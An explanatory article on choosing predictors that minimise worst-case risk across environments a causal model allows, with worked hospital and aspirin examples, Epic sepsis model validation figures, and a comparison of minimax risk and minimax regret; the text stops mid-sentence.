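# Minimax risk over causal environments: predicting well in the worst environment a causal model allows

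## What does it mean to minimise worst-case loss over environments generated by a causal model?

Predictors are often used in places that supplied none of their training data, as when doctors consult a model fitted to records from other hospitals. Standard statistical learning assumes that new cases follow the same probability distribution as the old ones. When they do not, error on the old data can badly understate error on the new. Minimax risk over causal environments is a criterion for choosing a predictor in this situation. It starts from a causal model, which describes how each variable arises from its direct causes, and a list of the parts of the model that may differ from place to place. Together these generate a set of possible distributions. Each candidate predictor's score is its average squared error in the distribution where it does worst, and the minimax predictor is the one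 with the lowest score.

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or an age group, with its own joint distribution of the covariates X (the inputs) and the target Y. Some environments arise because people deliberately change their covariates after seeing the predictor, and Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) study these in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. In their example, a driver picks a car of a different colour because the insurer's model links colour to claims.

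### Risk in a single environment

Take an invented clinical case. Y is a severity score for patients with a bloodstream infection, L is the bacterial load, which is a cause of severity, and T is the result of a blood test on the patient's chart. Doctors order the test under different policies. At hospital A they order it once a patient deteriorates, so high results go with high severity. At hospital B staff run it on everybody at admission, before the marker has had time to respond, and the result is noise. At hospital C doctors order it after a course of a drug that lowers the marker, and the sickest patients get the most of the drug, so high severity goes with low results. With every variable on a scale centred at zero, the data arise like this:

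L = N_L

Y = L + N_Y

T = aY + N_T

The three N terms are independent Gaussian noise, each with variance 1. The number a stands for the ordering policy and is 1 at hospital A, 0 at B and −1 at C.

The squared loss of a prediction f(X) is (Y − f(X))². The risk of f in environment e is its expected squared loss there, R_e(f) = E_e[(Y − f(X))²]. In a single environment the best predictor is the conditional mean m(X) = E_e[Y | X]. To see why, write the error of any other predictor f as (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − f(X)), square it and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes, because Y − m(X) averages to zero at every value of X, which leaves

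R_e(f) = E_e[(Y − m(X))²] + E_e[(m(X) − f(X))²].

The first term does not depend on f, and the second is zero only when f agrees with m. Kühne and colleagues prove the same for a wider set of losses, including the log loss for yes-or-no targets, but squared loss is enough for what follows.

At hospital A, the difference T − L equals N_Y + N_T. These two noises are the same size, so the best guess for N_Y, the noise in severity, is half the difference. The conditional mean of Y given all covariates is therefore L + (T − L)/2 = (L + T)/2, with risk 0.5. This is the plain regression an analyst would learn from hospital A's data. We can find its risk at the other hospitals by substituting their equations.

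| Hospital | a | Risk of (L + T)/2 | Risk of predicting L | Lowest possible risk there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

No single predictor matches the last column at every hospital, because the best one at hospital C is (L − T)/2, where the coefficient on the test result has the opposite sign. *Causally Invariant Predictor with Shift-Robustness* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation in which the relationship between the target and one of its effects also changes. The target's coefficient in the equation for that effect was 1 in training and ranged from −2 to 4 in the test environments. A linear regression on all covariates predicted much worse as the coefficient moved away from 1.

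### Mechanisms, interventions and d-separation

The three equations above form a structural causal model. Such a model has one equation per variable, giving the variable as a function of its direct causes (its parents) and a noise term independent of the other noise terms. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children, here L → Y → T, and contains no cycles. The mechanism of a variable is its conditional distribution given its parents. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution:

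p(l, y, t) = p(l) × p(y | l) × p(t | y).

Probability theory alone would also allow the factorisation p(t) × p(l | t) × p(y | l, t). The causal factorisation differs because it assumes modularity, which means that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. A new ordering policy changes only p(t | y), whereas in the non-causal factorisation it alters all three factors. Zheng and colleagues insist on the causal factorisation for this reason, since a small change in how the data arise may look like a change in almost everything under another factorisation. The idea is old in econometrics. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, credit Haavelmo with first formalising that a model predicting a target from its direct causes is unaffected by interventions on the other variables.

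An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. The simplest kind, written with the do-operator as do(T = t), replaces the equation for T with the constant t and so removes the arrow from Y into T. Deleting the mechanism of T from the formula gives p(l, y | do(t)) = p(l) × p(y | l). Setting a variable is therefore different from observing it. At hospital A, patients with a test result of 2 have an average severity of 4/3, so E[Y | T = 2] = 4/3. But E[Y | do(T = 2)] = 0, the average over all patients, because changing a patient's test result does not change the severity of their illness. Setting the bacterial load does change severity, and E[Y | do(L = 2)] = 2. A soft intervention replaces a mechanism with another mechanism instead of a constant. Moving from hospital A to hospital C is a soft intervention on T.

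The last tool is d-separation, a rule for finding conditional independences from the graph. A path is a sequence of variables joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set. Variables that are not d-separated can still be independent if effects happen to cancel. Faithfulness is the assumption that this does not happen. In the example, Y d-separates L from T, so for somebody who knows the severity and the hospital, the load doesn't help further in predicting the test result.

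Kühne and colleagues represent the environment as a node, E, with arrows into the variables whose mechanisms differ. The graph becomes L → Y → T ← E. The only path from E to Y runs through T, which is a collider on that path. Conditioning on L alone leaves the path blocked, so the distribution of Y given L is the same in every hospital. Conditioning on T as well opens the path. For example, a result of 2 suggests a sick patient at hospital A and a fairly well one at hospital C, so knowing the hospital helps interpret the result.

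### The family of environments and the criterion

In general, divide the covariates into stable variables X_S, whose mechanisms are the same everywhere, and mutable variables X_M, whose mechanisms may differ. Zheng and colleagues write the distribution in environment e as

p^e(x, y) = p(y | pa(y)) × ∏_{i in S} p(x_i | pa(x_i)) × ∏_{i in M} p^e(x_i | pa^e(x_i)),

where pa denotes the parents. Only the last product carries the index e. Even the list of parents of a mutable variable may vary, as when one hospital's policy takes account of the patient's age and another's does not. The family of environments consists of every distribution that results from changing the last product and keeping the rest fixed. In the example X_S is L, X_M is T, and the family contains every ordering policy, including many that no hospital has tried.

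The criterion is then

minimise over f: sup_e E_e[(Y − f(X))²].

The supremum (sup) is the least upper bound of the risks over the family. It replaces the maximum because an infinite family may have no worst member. For a fixed f, the supremum is the worst-case risk of f, and a minimax predictor makes this risk as small as possible. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) state the problem in nearly this form in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, and warn that a solution may not exist and, if it does, may not be unique.

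Suppose for the moment that only linear predictors αL + βT are available and that a can be any real number. The error is (1 − α − βa)L + (1 − βa)N_Y − βN_T, so the risk is

(1 − α − βa)² + (1 − βa)² + β².

If β is not zero, some policy a makes this arbitrarily large. The worst-case risk is therefore finite only when β = 0, where it equals (1 − α)² + 1 and is smallest at α = 1. So the minimax linear predictor is L, and its coefficients (1, 0) are those in the equation that generates Y. In linear models generally, as *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared loss over a rich enough set of environments.

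Bing and colleagues prove a nonlinear version for interventions that can set all the covariates to any values at once. They assume that Y = f_causal(parents) + noise and that no covariate is an effect of Y. When an intervention sets the covariates to x, the risk of a predictor f is (f_causal(x) − f(x))² plus the variance of the noise. The causal function is therefore the only minimax predictor, because any predictor that differs from it at some x has a higher risk under the intervention that sets the covariates to that x. However, this family of environments is very large. If the mechanisms of some effects of Y are stable, those effects carry information that is as reliable as the causes, and a predictor that uses only the causes wastes it.

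The formula as written rests on three assumptions. First, the target's own mechanism, p(y | pa(y)), is the same in every environment. In the example, this means infection leads to severe illness in the same way at all hospitals, which would fail if one of them had a new treatment that weakened the effect of the load. Second, the analyst knows or can learn which variables are mutable. Zheng and colleagues learn this with statistical tests, classifying a variable as mutable if it depends on the environment label no matter which of the other variables they condition on. These tests can detect only changes that occurred among the training environments. Third, there is no hidden common cause, such as an unrecorded frailty that raises both load and severity. The problem is harder when there is one.

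Christiansen and colleagues treat the causal model as a technical device. It must reproduce the training distribution and generate the right test distributions, but its other causal implications need not be true.

### Which shifts the family admits

The criterion gives useful answers only because part of the distribution stays fixed. If the target's mechanism could also change freely, then for any predictor f and any constant c there would be an environment in which Y = f(X) + c, so every predictor would have infinite worst-case risk. Bounding the target does not solve this. If Y lies between 0 and 1 and its mechanism can be anything, some environment puts Y at whichever end is further from the prediction. No predictor then has a worst-case risk below 1/4, and the constant 1/2, which ignores X, attains that. The target can shift somewhat if something else limits the shift. *Optimal worst-risk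 minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2023) allows the target to shift, but the shifts can be at most γ times as strong as any weighted average of those observed in training, for a chosen γ.

Distributionally robust optimisation is a more common way to limit shifts. It also minimises worst-case risk, but over a ball, the set of distributions within some distance ρ of the training distribution. Christiansen and colleagues mention two usual distances. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of the two densities) is usable only for distributions that put no weight outside the training data's range, while the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability mass, allows for new ranges. A ball admits small changes in every mechanism at once, whereas a causal family admits changes of any size, but only in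 the mutable mechanisms. Suppose hospital A is the training environment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence to a hospital with policy a is (a − 1)², so hospital C is at distance 4. A hospital where severity is higher by δ at every bacterial load is at distance δ²/2. The smallest ball that contains hospital C also contains hospitals where every patient is sicker by 2.8 units, nearly three times the standard deviation of N_Y, which the causal model rules out. It excludes a hospital with a = 4, at distance 9, which the causal family includes. Which set is the better description depends on whether the analyst knows where the changes occur or only that they are small.

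### All predictors, or a restricted class

The formula minimises over f without specifying which functions f may be. Published results differ on this, so "worst-case optimal" can mean different things in different papers. Zheng and colleagues minimise over all functions of the covariates, while Christiansen and colleagues minimise over a fixed class, which can be the linear functions or something larger.

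The choice can change the answer even in the hospital example. Suppose that A and C are the only environments. Among linear predictors, L is minimax, with a risk of 1. Averaging the risk formula over a = 1 and a = −1 gives (1 − α)² + 1 + 3β², so any other linear predictor has a risk above 1 in at least one of the two hospitals. Nonlinear predictors can do better because the size of the test result, ignoring its sign, relates to severity in the same way at both hospitals and carries some information. For example, L + (2/63)LT² has a risk of about 0.94 in both, so L is not minimax when nonlinear predictors are allowed.

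Kühne and colleagues prove a result of each kind. Among predictors that ignore the mutable effects of Y and everything downstream of them, one regression has the lowest risk in every environment, and so also in the worst one. To show that the same regression is minimax among all measurable functions (in practice, any function one could write down), they also need the family to contain interventions strong enough to make the ignored variables useless. They give an example without such interventions, where the regression is not minimax among all functions. Y is a fair coin flip, coded 0 or 1. X_2 is mutable and can depend on Y in any way. X_1 equals Y when X_2 = 0, and when X_2 = 1 it equals Y except for an error with a fixed probability p below one half. The restricted class can use neither covariate, since X_2 is a mutable effect of Y and X_1 lies downstream of it. The best predictor left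 in every environment is the constant 1/2, with risk 1/4. But a predictor that uses both covariates can give X_1 full weight when X_2 = 0 and less weight when X_2 = 1. Its risk never exceeds p(1 − p), which is always below 1/4 and is 0.09 for p = 0.1.

The family of distributions matters as much as the class. Kühne and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. If the conditional distribution of Y given a subset of covariates is the same in all environments, then by this theorem the regression of Y on that subset is minimax among all predictors. But the theorem uses a different family for each subset, consisting of all distributions that share that conditional distribution, and this family may include shifts that the causal model excludes. The regression on each such subset is therefore optimal for its own family, and the theorem does not help choose between subsets.

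### A test for minimax optimality

Minimising a supremum directly is awkward. Most proofs that some predictor is minimax go through a short argument instead.

Let P* be an environment in the family. If f is the best predictor in P*, and f has its highest risk in P*, then f is minimax among all predictors.

To prove this, let g be any other predictor. The worst-case risk of g is at least its risk in P*, which is at least the risk of f in P*, because f is best there. The risk of f in P* is its worst-case risk, so the worst-case risk of g is at least that of f.

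The argument also shows that f is the unique minimiser, up to values of X that have probability zero in P*. Any other predictor with the same worst-case risk would have to do as well as f in P*, and the best predictor in a single environment is unique. The argument also works for a restricted class of predictors if f is the best member of that class in P*.

In the hospital example, P* is hospital B. The test result there is noise, so the conditional mean of Y given both covariates is L. The risk of L is 1 at every hospital, so no hospital gives it a higher risk than B does. L is therefore minimax among all predictors, linear or nonlinear, both over the three hospitals and over the full range of ordering policies. Without hospital B the argument no longer applies, which is why the nonlinear predictor could do better when only A and C remained.

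Both conditions matter. Zheng and colleagues describe P* as the "hardest-to-predict" distribution, where even the best predictor has the most error, and they set out to prove a predictor minimax by showing that it is the best one there. An environment that passes the test is always hardest to predict, but a hardest-to-predict environment may fail the test. If the family contains only hospitals A and C, the lowest possible risk is 0.5 at each, so they are jointly hardest to predict. Yet the best predictor at A has a risk of 3.5 at C, compared with 1 for L. Being best in a hardest-to-predict environment therefore proves a predictor minimax only under further conditions on the family, for instance that mixtures of its members also belong to it.

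P* can also be a mixture of environments, because the worst-case risk of any g is at least its average risk over the mixture. If we pool patients from hospitals A and C in equal proportions, test results t and −t are equally likely at any given severity, so the best predictor for the pooled data depends only on L and the absolute value of T. Its risk is the same at both hospitals, so it is minimax for that pair.

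Sometimes no single P* is enough. Suppose that bacterial loads also differ between hospitals, and that severity is more variable at high loads. The regression of Y on L then has a higher risk where loads are higher, and there may be no worst hospital. Kühne and colleagues handle this by giving each environment e a partner, which is a member of the family in which f is the best predictor and has the same risk as in e. For the regression on L, a hospital's partner has the same distribution of loads but a test result unrelated to severity. The worst-case risk of any g is at least its risk in the partner, which is at least the risk of f in e. Since this holds for every e, f is minimax. They also prove a version for cases, including some linear models, where no exact partner exists but a sequence of environments comes arbitrarily close to being one.

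## Why judge a safety-critical predictor by its worst environment?

Minimizing the worst-case risk can raise the risk in the environment that actually occurs. In the hospital example, the minimax predictor is the bacterial load alone. If all future patients came from hospital A, choosing this predictor over the plain regression would double the risk from 0.5 to 1 without any benefit.

The main reason to judge a predictor by its worst environment is that worst-case risk is a bound. If a predictor has worst-case risk r, its expected squared error is at most r at every site in the family, including sites that have supplied no data. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a safeguard for unseen environments. The paper's example is a system that uses biomarkers and the volumes of brain regions to predict how well people with Alzheimer's disease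 manage everyday activities. For privacy reasons the system has no demographic information, so the patient population may change without any sign in its inputs, and the bound holds even if nobody notices the change.

The bound also needs no probabilities over future sites. An analyst who minimises average risk has to say how common each kind of site will be, and the proportions in the training data may only reflect which hospitals agreed to share their records.

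Finally, a predictor can have a low average risk and still fail in one environment. Suppose that 80% of a health system's patients are at hospital A and 10% each at B and C. The average risk of the plain regression is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.9, which is lower than the risk of 1 from using the bacterial load alone. But at hospital C its risk is 3.5. Severity has a variance of 2, so doctors there would make smaller errors if they ignored the model and assumed that every patient had average severity.

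### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The study was retrospective and covered December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021).

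The usual measure for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported.

Not all of that gap comes from a change of hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) evaluated one locally trained model within a single health system and found that its accuracy varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

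Comparisons between hospitals under a single definition are better evidence. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUC of the first version of Epic's model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a wider range for earlier external validations, from 0.47 to 0.83.

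Wong, Currey and colleagues mention that the first version may have performed poorly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the link between the order and sepsis depends on local practice, as with the blood test in the hospital example.

Epic's second version addressed some of these problems, and each site tuned it on its own past patients before use. It did better than the first version at every site, but its performance still varied between sites.

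| Health system | Visits | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The average AUC across sites, weighted by visits, is 0.89, largely because MetroHealth supplied almost half of the visits. That average is a poor guide to Michigan, where the model flagged 17% of patients without sepsis at the 60% threshold, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. The evaluation also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. These patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count, and the model is unreliable without one. How quickly a hospital runs blood counts depends on its staff and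 laboratory, so this mechanism also differs between sites.

Deploying a predictor can create a new environment. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that alerts may change when doctors order antibiotics and cultures, which the study used as part of its definition of sepsis. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced. In general, though, past frequencies are a weak basis for estimating the probability of an environment that does not exist until the predictor is in use.

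These studies show that performance varies between sites, but not that a minimax predictor would have done better. Nobody fitted one, and AUC measures ranking rather than squared error. Not all of the variation comes from relationships between variables changing across sites. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist centres, whose patients were more complex, and sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. Some of the gap might therefore remain even with the best possible predictor at each site. The main difference between minimax risk and minimax regret is whether they count this unavoidable error.

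### Wald's rule and Savage's regret

Minimax risk comes from Abraham Wald, who treated statistics as the study of decisions under uncertainty. In his framework, a statistician chooses a rule for turning observations into actions, and the loss depends on the action and an unknown state of the world. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) dates Wald's first proposal of the minimax rule to 1939. Wald recommended it for statisticians who choose not to assign probabilities to the states. After von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of games in 1944, Wald recast the problem as a game in which the statistician picks the rule and Nature picks the distribution. In causal minimax problems, the rule is a predictor and Nature picks the environment.

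Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951, according to WordDisk's *Leonard Savage*. The regret of a predictor f in environment e is its risk there minus the lowest risk that any predictor in the class achieves there:

Regret_e(f) = R_e(f) − inf_g R_e(g).

Minimax regret selects the predictor with the smallest maximum regret over the family of environments. Regret excludes error that no predictor in the class could have avoided.

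Minimising the worst-case risk and minimising the worst-case regret can give different predictions even when there are no covariates. Suppose we must predict the same constant c at two sites. Outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1 at the quiet site, and mean 2 and variance 9 at the noisy site. The risk of a constant is the variance plus the squared distance from c to the mean, so the risks are 1 + c² and 9 + (c − 2)². The noisy site has the higher risk for any c below 3, so the larger risk is smallest at c = 2, where the noisy site's risk is lowest. The regrets are c² and (c − 2)², and the larger of these is smallest at c = 1.

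| Criterion | c | Risk, quiet site | Risk, noisy site | Regret, quiet site | Regret, noisy site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax risk | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Average risk, 90% of patients at the quiet site | 0.2 | 1.04 | 12.24 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

The noisy site determines the minimax choice, c = 2. Moving from c = 1 to c = 2 lowers the noisy site's risk from 10 to 9 and raises the quiet site's risk from 2 to 5. More generally, keep the means at 0 and 2, and let d be the variance at the second site minus the variance at the first. When d is between −4 and 4, the minimax constant is 1 + d/4, where the two risks are equal. Outside that range, it is the mean of the noisier site. The minimax regret constant is 1 for every d.

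Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a similar example. One distribution always produces 0.1 and the other is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The only predictions available are 0.3 and 0.6. Minimizing the worst-case risk selects 0.6, because its risk on the coin flip is 0.26 instead of 0.29, even though its risk on the constant is much higher (0.25 instead of 0.04). The worst-case regret is 0.21 for predicting 0.6 and 0.03 for predicting 0.3.

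Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) explain this in general terms in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*. If the noise in each environment has the same variance at all covariate values, and the class contains the best predictor for each environment, then the regret in an environment is the average squared distance between f and that environment's conditional mean, so the noise does not affect it.

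Regret also gives a guarantee that can still hold when the noise changes. Freni and colleagues consider new environments whose conditional mean is a weighted average of the training ones and whose covariates have the same distribution. If the class of predictors contains all such averages, the regret in these environments is no higher than in the worst training environment. The corresponding claim for squared error can fail. In the two-site example, predicting c = 2 at a third site with mean 1 and variance 20 gives a regret of 1, below the 4 at the quiet site, but a risk of 21, above 9.

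Regret ignores unavoidable error, so a predictor can have small regret at a site and still be nearly useless there. Minimax risk suits cases where the error must stay below a fixed limit. For example, if doctors can use the predictions safely only when the expected squared error is below 9.5, then c = 2 is acceptable at both sites and c = 1 is not. Regret is the better measure for comparing how well several predictors serve each site given what is achievable there.

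Minimax regret has its own defect, as another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Three predictors have risks of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 (say 0.51) under one distribution, and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 under another. Their worst regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second predictor. Minimax risk selects the third, which is almost as good as the second under the first distribution and far better under the other. Agarwal and Zhang call this arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects the second only because the class includes the first predictor, which neither criterion would choose. Without it, the lowest risk under the first distribution rises from 0 to 0.5, the third predictor's worst regret falls to 0.01, and minimax regret selects the third too. An analyst who uses regret must therefore justify the whole class of predictors, including those nobody intends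 to deploy.

Worst-case risk and worst-case regret also rank predictors differently in the hospital example. Over hospitals A, B and C, the minimax predictor L has a regret of 0.5 at A and C and 0 at B. The nonlinear predictor L + (2/63)LT² has a regret of about 0.44 at A and C and 0.003 at B. Its worst regret is therefore lower than L's, but its worst risk, 1.003 at hospital B, is slightly higher. So a proof that a predictor minimises worst-case risk does not show that it also minimises worst-case regret.

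### Average risk and worst-group training

Savage later turned against minimax rules, listing them in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) among "ill-founded frequentistic devices". He argues that studying admissibility leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. A predictor is admissible if no other predictor does at least as well at every site and better at one or more.

In the two-site example, the admissible constants run from 0 to 2. If the noisy site supplies a share w of the patients, the constant with the lowest average risk is 2w. Each admissible constant is the best average choice for exactly one w, so someone who picks c = 2 acts as though every patient will come from the noisy site. Savage's followers can fairly ask why someone who does not believe this should act as though it were true.

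Wald would have denied that the choice expresses a belief. Giocoli describes him as using prior probabilities as a mathematical tool while rejecting them as a philosophy. The bound of 9 holds for every w, whereas an analyst who assumes w = 0.1 and predicts 0.2 incurs a risk of 12.24 at the noisy site. Average risk seems the better criterion when one organisation bears all the losses and knows where its patients will come from. The case for minimax risk is stronger when the proportions are guesses, or when low error at one site does not help the people harmed at another.

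Worst-group training is closer to the causal criterion. It minimises the highest risk among the training environments and requires no causal model. Its guarantee, as Freni and colleagues state it, is that for any predictor, the highest risk over all mixtures of the training environments equals the highest risk among the environments themselves. For squared error, this holds because the risk in a mixture is a weighted average of the risks in its parts. They prove the same equality for regret.

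The guarantee covers a new hospital whose patients are a mix of those at the old ones, but not a hospital with a new ordering policy. If the training data come only from hospitals A and C, worst-group training ranks L + (2/63)LT² above L. At a hospital with a = 4, where test results respond much more strongly to severity, the nonlinear predictor's risk is about 8.6, while L's is still 1. The causal family includes that hospital, but using this family requires the analyst to be right about which mechanisms stay fixed.

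A worst-case objective doesn't help if the model is fitted badly. Freni and colleagues simulated three training environments and measured the average squared distance between several methods' fitted functions and the true minimax function. The distance was 6.97 for a standard random forest, which ignores the environments, and 2.25 for their own forest, which minimises the highest risk. A neural network with the same worst-case objective did worse than the standard forest, with a distance of 11.88.

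### Objections to the criterion

Minimax risk gives up accuracy at ordinary sites to protect against sites that may never occur, so critics often call it too pessimistic. How much accuracy it gives up depends on the family of environments. In the hospital example, suppose that every future hospital is like A or C. Predicting from the bacterial load alone then has a lower average risk than the plain regression once more than one in six patients come from a hospital like C, so choosing it takes little pessimism. If the alternative to A is B, where the test result is merely useless, the threshold is one in two. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, argue that families specified in advance are often too conservative, and use differences between training environments to limit the direction and size of the shifts. Liu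 and colleagues worry instead that researchers limit shifts for mathematical convenience and so leave out changes that happen in practice.

A more basic objection is that the answer depends on who chooses the family of environments. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) takes the class of possible distributions as given, and the theory offers no way to check it. Adding a third site with mean −3 and variance 9 to the two-site example moves the minimax constant from 2 to −0.5, with a worst-case risk of 15.25. A vendor could report a much lower worst-case risk by leaving that site out.

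Average risk has the same problem, since it requires a list of sites as well as their weights. A causal model at least replaces the list with claims that specialists can dispute, such as whether hospitals differ in their test-ordering policies or in the effect of an infection. But a worst-case figure means little unless the family of environments is published with it.

A bound on a site's average error also does not guarantee a small error for any individual patient. A risk (expected squared error) of 9 could mean an error of 3 for every patient, or an error of 30 for one patient in a hundred and none for the rest. The bound does limit how common large errors are. If the risk is at most 9, at most 9% of patients can have an error of 10 or more, because otherwise those patients alone would push the average squared error above 9.

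Analysts can also define environments more finely, for example by treating each hospital department as one. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared the departments of a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Different numbers of patients may explain part of this gap, but a bound for the whole hospital could miss a failure in one department. Finer divisions also leave less data in each environment, which makes estimates of the worst risk less reliable.

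Squared error treats over-prediction and under-prediction alike, although missing a severe infection is usually worse than raising a false alarm. False alarms also burden hospitals. When Wong, Currey and colleagues looked 12 hours ahead, hospitals had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis. The minimax rule does not require squared error. Wald's framework has a weight function for the relative importance of different errors, and Giocoli notes that Wald considered the choice of this function to be outside mathematics and statistics.

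Changing the loss changes the best predictor. If a patient's severity is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the best prediction under squared error is 5. If under-prediction counts four times as much as over-prediction, the best prediction is 8. Under this second loss, the best predictor in a single environment is no longer the conditional mean, so results about minimax predictors that rely on the conditional mean would need new proofs.

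## What is a conditional interventional expectation, and why is it the same in every environment?

A predictor that leaves out every mechanism that may change has no reason to differ between environments. The conditional interventional expectation is built on this idea. It is the mean of Y given the stable variables when somebody sets the mutable variables from outside:

f_S(x) = E[Y | x_S, do(x_M)].

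We can use f_S without intervening on anything. For each patient, x_M is the actual values of the mutable variables, and f_S treats those values as if an outsider had assigned them without looking at the patient. In the hospital example, a test result assigned this way carries no information about severity, so f_S is the bacterial load L. In other models, f_S still depends on the values of the mutable variables.

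### The aspirin example

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, proposed predicting in this way and called the method graph surgery. In their example, doctors want to diagnose lung cancer (Y) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K) raises the risk of lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but the data do not record who smokes. Hospitals differ in their prescription policy p(a | k) and in nothing else. The joint distribution is

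p(k) × p(y | k) × p^e(a | k) × p(c | y, a).

Deleting the policy and summing over k leaves p(y) × p(c | y, a), so the probability of cancer given C and do(A) is proportional to this product.

As an invented example, suppose 10% of patients have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of those with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, the figures are 40% and 5%. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the two products are 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for cancer and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for no cancer, so the probability of cancer is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.045), or about 47%.

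| | Chest pain | No chest pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes aspirin | 47% | 7% |
| Takes no aspirin | 31% | 3% |

Aspirin use changes the prediction because, in this example, aspirin removes only half of the pain from cancer but three quarters of the pain from other causes. Pain that persists despite aspirin is therefore stronger evidence of cancer than pain without aspirin.

In an ordinary conditional probability, taking aspirin is also evidence about smoking. Suppose a quarter of patients smoke, and 28% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers have cancer, which is again 10% overall. At one hospital, doctors give aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and 63% of the aspirin takers with chest pain have cancer. At a second hospital, doctors give aspirin to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers, and 33% of the aspirin takers with chest pain have cancer. A model trained at the first hospital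 would therefore predict 63% at the second, where the correct figure is 33%.

The surgery prediction is 47% at both hospitals, but the true frequency is not 47% at either. It would be 47% at a hospital that gave out aspirin without regard to smoking. So f_S is the same function in every environment, but it need not equal each environment's own conditional mean.

Before this work, people usually sought a stable predictor by looking for a subset of the covariates given which Y has the same distribution in every environment. Here the only such subset is the empty one. Aspirin use is a collider on the path from the environment through A and K to Y, and chest pain is a descendant of that collider, so conditioning on either opens the path. A regression on the empty subset predicts 10% for every patient, whereas the surgery predictions range from 3% to 47%.

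### Deleting, normalising and averaging

The general derivation has the same three steps. In the causal factorisation of p^e(x, y), only the mechanisms of the mutable variables carry the index e. Setting those variables to x_M deletes their mechanisms:

p(x_S, y | do(x_M)) = p(y | pa(y)) × ∏_{i in S} p(x_i | pa(x_i)).

On the right-hand side, the values x_M still appear wherever a mutable variable is a parent of Y or of a stable variable.

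The next step turns this joint density into a conditional one, by dividing by its total over all values of y:

p(y | x_S, do(x_M)) = p(x_S, y | do(x_M)) / ∫ p(x_S, y′ | do(x_M)) dy′.

Finally, f_S is the mean of this distribution:

f_S(x) = ∫ y × p(y | x_S, do(x_M)) dy.

The index e occurred only in the product that the intervention deleted, so none of the last three expressions contains it. This proves that f_S is the same in every environment, which is how Zheng and colleagues state the result. A mutable mechanism may become stronger, change sign, stop being linear or start to depend on new variables without affecting f_S, because the intervention deletes the whole factor.

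Subbaswamy and colleagues prove the same thing from the graph. The environment node points only to the mutable variables, and the intervention do(x_M) removes every arrow into them. The environment node then has no arrows left, so no path connects it to Y, and the distribution of Y after the intervention cannot depend on it.

It is worth asking which variables f_S actually uses. In the division step, any factor that does not involve y appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. What remains is

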